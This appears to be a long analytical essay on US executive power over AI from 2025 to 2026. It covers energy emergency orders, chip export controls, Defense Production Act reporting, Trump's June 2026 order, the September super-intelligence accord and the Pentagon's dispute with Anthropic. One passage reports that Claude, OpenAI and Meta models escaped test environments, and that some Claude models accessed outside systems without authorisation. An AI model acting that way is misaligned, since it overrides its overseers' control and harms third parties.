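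The coal determination, also published by the Federal Register (2026), does mention AI. In it Trump wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for military bases, industrial expansion and technologies "such as artificial intelligence". Rich Nolan, the head of the National Mining Association, also mentioned AI when he welcomed the decision, according to E&E News' *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*.

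The determinations make federal support available, to the extent that Congress has funded it, but they don't require anyone to do anything. This power is milder than an order to keep a plant open, and it mainly affects taxpayers and the companies that receive support.

### AI demand and fossil-fuel policy

Concern about AI's electricity use began outside the White House. In March 2025 Jennifer Curran, a senior MISO executive, told a House committee about "unexpected demand for energy-hungry data centers", and warned that old plants might close faster than new ones could replace them. NERC gave much the same warning in its assessments. Even an administration with no interest in coal would have had to consider whether the grid could support the AI industry.

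The administration's choice of remedies is harder to explain by concern about AI, because a government that feared losing an AI race for lack of power would have had good reason to accept electricity from any source. On the day he declared the emergency, Trump halted grants for energy projects across the country, and his administration paused approvals for wind power. In December 2025 it stopped work on five large wind farms off the East Coast, some of which were already delivering electricity. The emergency procedures also excluded solar panels and batteries, which made up most of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add that year.

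Officials answer that data centres run day and night, whereas wind and solar power are intermittent. They can add that an existing coal plant supplies power now, while a new gas plant may wait years for a turbine. These are reasonable grounds for keeping Campbell open for a time, but not for stopping construction of a nearly finished wind farm.

The timing also suggests that AI was a supporting argument. Trump had promised during his campaign to declare an emergency over energy costs. Wright first ordered Campbell to stay open because of one summer's reserves, and cited AI only when he needed reasons to keep it open longer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), which announced the seventh order, cited winter storms and did not mention AI. The administration would probably have done most of this without an AI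 boom, but the boom made its demand forecasts more credible and gave it a national-security reason to favour coal.

In May 2026 the department did issue an emergency order aimed at data centres. For three days from 18 May, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, could disconnect data centres that had their own backup generators, as a last resort before imposing rolling blackouts on everyone else. Howland reported that PJM had asked for help during hot weather, when several plants were closed for maintenance.

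## Export controls on AI chips

Competition with China has enlarged executive power over AI most clearly in export control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting which AI chips companies may sell to China, and it later restricted which Chinese-owned companies elsewhere may buy them. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how much computing power data centres abroad may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. The Energy Department needed a new emergency order every 90 days to keep coal plants open, but the chip rules needed no emergency because Congress gave the executive a permanent power over exports in 2018. For most of the 24 years before that, presidents had kept the same export control system going by declaring emergencies.

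### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign buyers it considers threats, and it restricts certain end uses, such as work on weapons. Exporters need a licence for any shipment that falls under these controls, and BIS can refuse the licence, grant it with conditions or later revoke it. The controls still apply when one foreign company passes an item to another. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. This matters because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan.

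The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) reports that only 0.4 per cent of exports by value needed a licence in 2019, when BIS denied about 1 per cent of applications for physical goods. But BIS can extend the controls quickly, and can even impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022, six weeks before the first public chip rule.

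Federal agencies must normally publish a draft rule, take comments and defend the final rule in court if sued. The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2018), exempts export controls from most of these requirements, including the usual judicial review. A company can still argue that a rule violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute, but it cannot bring the ordinary claim that the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. Unlike the states that challenged the Campbell coal order, a chip maker has no emergency finding to attack. The president must explain changes to the regulations in advance to one committee in each chamber of Congress, but does not need the committees' approval.

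### From declared emergencies to a permanent law

Congress gave the president control over exports of military equipment in 1940 and over civilian goods in 1942. In 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, it created its first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls. Congress put expiry dates on these powers, and from the 1970s it often failed to renew them in time. When the export law lapsed in 1976, Gerald Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the law Roosevelt had used to close the banks. Later presidents used IEEPA in the same way.

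Between 1994 and 2018 the regular export statute was in force for only about ten months. In 2001 George W. Bush declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat "in light of the expiration" of the statute. The emergency was largely that Congress had not renewed it. Presidents then extended the emergency by annual notices, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* recounts. This was an unusually modest use of emergency power, since it preserved a system that Congress had designed and could have renewed at any time.

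Congress made the power permanent in the defence act of August 2018. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps that might let "artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach potential adversaries such as Beijing. So Congress had AI and China in mind when it granted the power, more than four years before the chip rules.

The 2018 Act makes emergency authority unnecessary for controlling chip shipments. Under Justice Jackson's test, a president's authority is strongest when he relies on the Act, and he does not have to renew an emergency declaration each year. But the Act controls commodities, software and technology, and some dealings with China involve none of these. When Joe Biden wanted to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies in August 2023, he had to declare a new emergency under IEEPA.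 His administration also relied on IEEPA for requirements on cloud providers, because renting out a computer does not export it. Presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency after 2018, partly because the Act left some older sanctions on weapons proliferation to IEEPA.

Permanent power can also be less constrained than emergency power. Under the 2018 Act, the president is to use controls "only to the extent necessary" and after considering their effect on the economy. Because there is so little judicial review, the executive mostly decides for itself whether it has met those conditions.

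### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS required licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, for supplying Chinese supercomputers and for exporting certain chip-making equipment. American citizens also needed a licence to support advanced chip production there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect before the public had commented. According to BIS, the equipment restrictions applied on the day it filed the rule, and the limits on American citizens applied five days later.

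The 2018 Act requires public comment when the government adds "emerging and foundational technologies" to the controls. BIS chose not to use that procedure because of an urgent need to counter China's "malign activities", according to the law firm Wiley's *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. BIS thus cited urgency to avoid a procedural step, as a president does in an emergency, but without an emergency declaration.

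BIS (2022) gave its official reasons in ordinary security language, citing weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, however, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which is race framing even without the word "race". Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) connects the speech to the rules and calls the approach "technology containment".

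In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company operated, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. BIS called the chips "critical for military advantage", which comes close to arms-race framing.

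### The diffusion framework

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries could not buy them, and most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

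BIS said it wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security safeguards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The White House added a competitive aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The controls now covered sales to countries such as Switzerland and India, although Congress had granted the underlying power with adversaries in mind.

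On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A Commerce Department spokesperson had said that a simpler replacement would ensure "American AI dominance". The administration also had other reasons to drop the rule, since chip makers and friendly governments had objected to it. The executive had created a worldwide licensing system and suspended it within four months, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. But the administration did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. Companies had to work out for themselves which older duties still applied, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the guidance.

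### Selling chips in order to win

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. It gave an ordinary security reason, that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July it had decided to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

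The officials who tightened the controls and those who loosened them were both arguing about how to win the AI race. One side held that chips are the scarce input for AI, so each one sold to China reduces the American lead. The other held that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and the money will help Huawei catch up. Framing AI as a race cannot settle which side is right, because that depends on how fast China can produce good chips of its own and how much American chips improve its models in the meantime.

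The 2018 Act supports both views, so it cannot settle the dispute either. It lists preserving America's "qualitative military superiority" among the purposes of export control, but also requires the government to maintain American technological leadership, which it says depends on companies being "competitive in global markets". A president can therefore tighten or loosen the controls and claim to be carrying out the wishes of Congress.

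In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. The deal was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and, under the 2018 Act, "no fee may be charged" for considering a licence application. But the companies wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue.

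In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. He said the sales would protect national security and support American jobs. This time the administration collected the money through a tariff on chips that entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. It imposed the tariff under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which Carter had used for his oil import fee. The Supreme Court's tariff decision a month later concerned only IEEPA, not this law.

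The licensing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, set conditions that put American buyers first. For any given chip, a company could ship China at most half the number it shipped to customers in the United States, and it had to show that the Chinese orders would not take factory capacity from American ones. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

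The administration also traded controls for concessions. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses they owned. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, BIS suspended the new rule for a year, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). The exchange may have been sensible, since access to rare earths is also a security interest. But it is hard to convince a foreign government that a control is essential to national security after negotiating over it.

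### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still use advanced chips legally by renting time on them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule of 19 November restricts this by regulating the supply of chips to data centres, not the rental itself. Suppliers need a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to companies whose owners are based there.

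"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

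With this rule, the administration used the 2018 Act to do something close to what the Biden administration had tried to do under an emergency statute. This stretches the power, because the harm lies in a service but the rule controls hardware, sometimes long after its sale. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and finally repeals most of the diffusion framework. It thus brings back some of the licensing that the administration had rejected in 2025, but only for those countries.

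BIS (2026), the official explanation of the rule, did not mention a race. It called the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, and said the rule would stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Congress gave that job to the commerce secretary, in consultation with other departments, so the White House had apparently tightened its control over a power the executive branch already held.

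### The defence bill of December 2026

Many members of Congress think that the president has used this power too little. In 2025 some of them tried to make chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers first, through the GAIN AI Act, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. In July 2026 supporters got three new measures into the next one, and China objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the measures as they stood in early December:

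- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

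Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the first measure, used the language of war when he said that selling China the best chips would "help our enemy" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). He cited a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57 per cent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them. When asked to weigh China's possible "military advantage" against American companies' freedom to sell, 64 per cent chose preventing the advantage and 24 per cent chose the sales, though the question's wording probably helped Banks's side.

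Outside Congress, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should pass without the chip measures, to protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that leaders expected to release the full bill within days. Congress had not yet voted on it.

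The measures would increase the government's power over chip makers and foreign suppliers while reducing the president's discretion. The temporary ban would limit him most, because he could not license the banned chips even as part of a trade deal. The 30-day review would probably limit him less, because after *Chadha* he could veto any attempt by Congress to block a licence. Congress has long had a similar right to review large arms sales but has never blocked one that way.

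## Government access to frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department can use export controls to decide who buys AI chips, but it learns little from them about the models that American companies train at home. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models. He also cited a national emergency over cyberattacks to seek information about foreigners who rented American computers. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. When a new generation of models worried some of his officials in 2026, he asked companies to submit them for voluntary testing. Biden had justified compelling companies mainly by the dangers of AI. Trump talked more about beating China but claimed less power over the companies, which is the opposite of what critics of war language would have expected.

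### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, or escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards before release.

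Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose two duties:

- Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intention to, had to keep the government informed about its training, about who held the model weights and how they protected them, and about red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.
- Anybody who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

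Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so Biden set temporary thresholds based on computing power. The reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The rules also covered any cluster of machines in one data centre that were joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, probably took about a fifth of that number to train, so the duty to report on models mostly concerned the next generation.

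In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the leading AI developers. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Biden did not declare an emergency over AI, and the Defense Production Act did not require one, so Republican critics' objection that there was no emergency fails in law. A better objection is that his order did not fit the Act's purpose. Congress let the president collect information so that he could administer a law about supplies for national defence, and officials had mostly used this power to survey particular industries. Biden wanted to know whether AI models were safe, not to secure a supply of them. In the order, he presented this question about safety as one about supply by giving the aim as the "continuous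 availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

That argument has some merit. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and a government that relies on a model has reason to ask whether anyone can steal or sabotage it. But a duty to report test results continuously resembles regulation more than a survey, and the same reasoning could justify safety reports on almost any important product. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Judges have since read IEEPA and the Federal Power Act narrowly, and they might well have read the Defense Production Act more narrowly than Biden did.

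### The cloud rules and the cyber emergency

A foreign company could also train a powerful model on computers rented from an American cloud provider. To find out about such cases, Biden used IEEPA and an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities". He told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreigner used their computers to train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. Until officials chose better criteria, the rules would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster as large as those Biden wanted companies to report.

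Obama declared the emergency over cyberattacks, years before any language model could have helped much with one. A foreign start-up does not attack anyone by training a language model, so Biden had to stretch the emergency to cover a technology that might later assist an attack. The reporting duty was closer to the purpose of IEEPA, which lets the president demand records of dealings with foreigners. The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024 but never made it final, so cloud providers never had to comply.

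Trump had laid the groundwork for these rules on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, when he used the same emergency to start work on identity checks for foreign cloud customers. He kept the emergency after revoking Biden's AI order. In June 2025 he again cited IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act when he amended earlier orders on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2025). A later president could still use the emergency to revive the cloud rules.

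### Biden's language of safety

Biden presented Executive Order 14110 as a way to make AI safe. He wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI responsibly, and he listed fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and risks to national security among the possible harms. He also wrote that rapid progress "compels the United States to lead", but he defined leadership partly as building safeguards and promoting them abroad, even with America's competitors. By that definition, another country could adopt the same safeguards without the United States losing anything, so it is hard to call his argument race framing.

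In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, begins with advancing American leadership and ends with safety, security and trustworthiness. His officials spoke of safety mostly when dealing with American developers and of competition mostly when dealing with China, as in the chip controls.

### The order of June 2026

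In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. By June the model had found thousands of flaws, according to Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In early May *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of powerful models before release. Hardin (2026) called Mythos "a wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.

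Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (PBS). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

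Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR identified two differences between them in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The draft had also been voluntary, so Trump's concern about the lead, or the lobbying behind it, shortened the government's access to each model by up to 60 days but did not change the basic design.

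*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

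Biden's thresholds were crude, but any developer could work out whether a model crossed them. The NSA's tests measure a dangerous ability directly, though only in one field. The tests are classified, so developers have to rely on the agency's judgement.

Biden asked companies for documents, including the results of their own tests, from the planning of a training run onwards. Under Trump's order, officials instead get the model and can test it themselves, which leaves a company less room to choose flattering results. But officials get it only shortly before its release to partners, and Trump did not ask for reports on training plans, computing clusters or the security of model weights. If a company used a model only internally, the 30 days might never begin.

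The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing, and notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Trump issued a separate memorandum in June on national security uses of AI. By October the Commerce Department had overseen reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

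### The accord of September 2026

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that they had lost control of models during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had also gone beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

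On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term covers the same technology as the existing legal definition, so the name change imposed no new duties on companies.

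The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The government has no role in these layers, so officials may learn less from the accord than from Biden's reports or the June reviews.

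Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". The accord leaves open whether Congress or an agency should later turn the measures into law.

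Trump then created a task force to carry on the work, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

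- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before anyone had examined a model.

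### What happens if a company refuses

Of these measures, only the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act bound AI developers. Anyone who wilfully withholds information that the government has properly required under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but its executives might take the risk of prison more seriously. Breaking a rule issued under IEEPA can bring up to twenty years in prison, but the cloud rules under that law never took effect.

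A company that declines a review under the June 2026 order can still release its model. The order required agencies to build the tests and design the framework, but neither it nor the accord sets penalties for developers.

Administration officials think other laws will make the promises matter. Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and sits on the task force, told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law. If an auditor warns a board about a dangerous model and the company tells investors that all is well, the investors may be able to sue. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives its customers about safety. However, both laws punish false statements, so a company that openly left the accord would probably not violate either. Proving that a company had broken standards it wrote for itself would also be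 hard. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Industry custom may put more pressure on companies than the text of either document does. The law firm Taft suggests in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part in the June reviews may become an industry norm. If it did, a developer that skipped the review and then released a model that caused damage would have to justify itself in court, where judges can consider an industry's usual precautions when deciding whether a company was negligent. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could also provide a foundation for more substantial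 federal oversight.

### Why Trump asked for agreement

Trump said he rejected the May draft because of the race with China. Kupor told Curi that everyone in the administration agreed "we need to win". Trump said in a television interview broadcast on 8 November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). These remarks are fairly direct evidence that framing AI as a race limited what Trump was willing to ask of the companies.

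The AI race with China can be used to argue for or against compulsory rules for AI companies. Trump treated the companies' speed as the American advantage, so in his view anything that slowed them would help China. A president who worried more about Chinese spies stealing model weights could cite the same race to demand compulsory security reports. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have used competition with China to justify compulsory controls on chips.

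Party affiliation explains some of the difference. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, and restoring its reporting requirements would have been embarrassing. But Trump had begun work on identity checks for cloud customers, and he has used the Defense Production Act freely to support energy production. The FRONTIER Act, which would make audits compulsory, also has a Republican sponsor. The administration was divided too. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared it would slow development.

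The models' growing cyber abilities explain why Trump returned to the subject. His June order followed Mythos by about two months and concentrated on hacking, whereas Biden had also asked about biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. The summer's incidents also shaped the accord, which deals specifically with models that enter systems unexpectedly. Neither development explains why Trump chose voluntary measures. If danger alone led presidents to use compulsion, Trump had more reason to use it in September 2026 than Biden had in October 2023, when most of the risks in Biden's order were still forecasts.

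Trump could also rely on voluntary requests because companies had become used to agreeing to them. Seven companies gave Biden voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, three months before his executive order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Biden told the institute in his national security memorandum to seek more such tests. Biden had therefore combined voluntary testing with compulsory reporting, and Trump revived only the voluntary testing.

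The companies have strong reasons to keep the government's goodwill. Nvidia needs licences to sell advanced chips to China, the model developers want federal contracts and electricity, and Anthropic is in a dispute with the Pentagon that threatens its government business. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". Nobody has shown that officials threatened a company to make it submit a model or sign the accord, and the companies had other motives, including fear of stricter laws. But a president with many other ways to reward or punish AI companies may not need a statute to get access to their models. A developer could have challenged Biden's reporting duty in court, but one that submits a model to stay on good terms with the White House has no order to challenge.

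## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. President Biden had used the Act to make AI developers report information, but Hegseth proposed to use it to dictate the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude. He never did so, and instead designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, neither of which requires a declared emergency. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

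### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

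In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. On surveillance, he argued that existing law predated what AI had made possible, so a use could be lawful but dangerous. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

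The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations may go ahead. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. A commander has good reason not to depend on a phone call to a company during an operation, but the Pentagon could have removed that dependence by buying from a competitor.

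### The ultimatum of February 2026

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

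The next day President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He promised to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude.

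Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close". That message is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of 2 March, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

The government never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, although some web pages treat Hegseth's threat as a use of it. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), published on the day of the deadline, reported only a threat to invoke it. Neither his post nor Trump's cited the Act, and Judge Lin also treats its use only as a threat. Trump did invoke the Act in June, to replace munitions used up in the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

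### What the Defense Production Act can compel

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the day after the ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out what the government could have demanded. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, which covers compulsory orders. Biden had used the much milder power to collect information, and Republicans had called even that "overreach".

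The government can require a company to fill its order for an existing product before anyone else's. For Anthropic, that would have meant processing the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of other customers'. This power has a well-established legal basis, and the government often uses it, including for software. It would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and objected only to the terms.

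Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it can perform, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. The government could have argued that Claude without the usage policy was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the service it sold, and that it did not offer Claude without them to anyone.

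Each side could cite the regulations in its favour. A company may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. However, he cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so a court would have had few precedents to follow.

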